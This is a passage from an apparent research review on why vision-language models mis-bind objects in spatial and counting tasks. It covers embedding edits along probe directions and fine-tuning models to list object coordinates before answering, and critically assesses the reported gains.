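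This is good evidence that weak tags are a cause of the errors. The method isn't a usable repair, because the experimenter has to know where the right object is to choose the replacement. Even with the replacement, the model was wrong 30% of the time with 16 objects, so something after tag selection must also fail.

Cui and colleagues tried a repair that doesn't need the object's location. They took the directions $w_i$ that their probes use to detect order and added them to every visual embedding:

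$$e_t\leftarrow e_t+\alpha_i\,w_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of the edit. With the best strength for each picture, the edit corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors on COCO relations and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4b's. Edits in random directions corrected 13.1% and 9.6%, respectively. But choosing the best strength for each picture requires knowing the right answer, and the calculation assumes that the edit never makes a correct answer wrong. An appendix gives a fairer comparison that uses one strength for all pictures and retests every answer.

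| | Qwen2-VL-2B | Errors fixed / correct answers broken | Gemma-3-4b | Errors fixed / correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60.0% | – | 52.7% | – |
| Order directions added | 70.9% | 36.9% / 6.4% | 53.6% | 22.6% / 18.5% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 75.2% | 65.3% / 18.2% | 46.4% | 35.6% / 44.0% |

The edit produced a net gain of 11 points for Qwen2-VL-2B but less than one for Gemma. Prompting Qwen2-VL-2B to reason first helped it more than the edit did and needs no access to the model's internals, but the same prompt hurt Gemma's performance. On seven benchmarks unrelated to spatial questions, the edit lowered scores by at most five points.

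It is also unclear why the edit works. As written, the formula adds the same vector to every embedding, which would leave the difference between the left and right patches unchanged. Later layers rescale their inputs, so a uniform shift can still have an effect, but "strengthening the order signal" may not describe that effect accurately.

Haputhanthri and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering, and another to answer directly. In the search task, each picture contained 50 coloured letters, and the training pictures had at most one target. Both copies learned this almost perfectly. When the test pictures contained several targets, which should be easier, only the copy that listed the objects first still did well. In the counting task, the copies were trained on up to ten objects and tested on 11 to 15. The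 accuracy of the copy that answered directly fell to zero on the larger counts, while the other copy continued to do well.

Pointing seems to make the model attend to one object at a time. In Molmo-7B, which was already trained to point, attention in the middle layers concentrated on each object as the model wrote its coordinates. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. A few attention heads in layer 19 account for most of this control.

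They conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, which is fair for the synthetic letters and shapes but too strong for photographs. When they trained both kinds of model to count things in real pictures, the pointing copy did better on larger numbers, but both did poorly even on numbers that appeared in training. The pointing copy was also trained on a full list of objects for each picture, while the direct copy was given only a single word or number, so some of the pointing copy's advantage may come from the richer training data. Writing such lists is feasible for generated pictures and one task at a time, but the team does not expect it to scale to general use.
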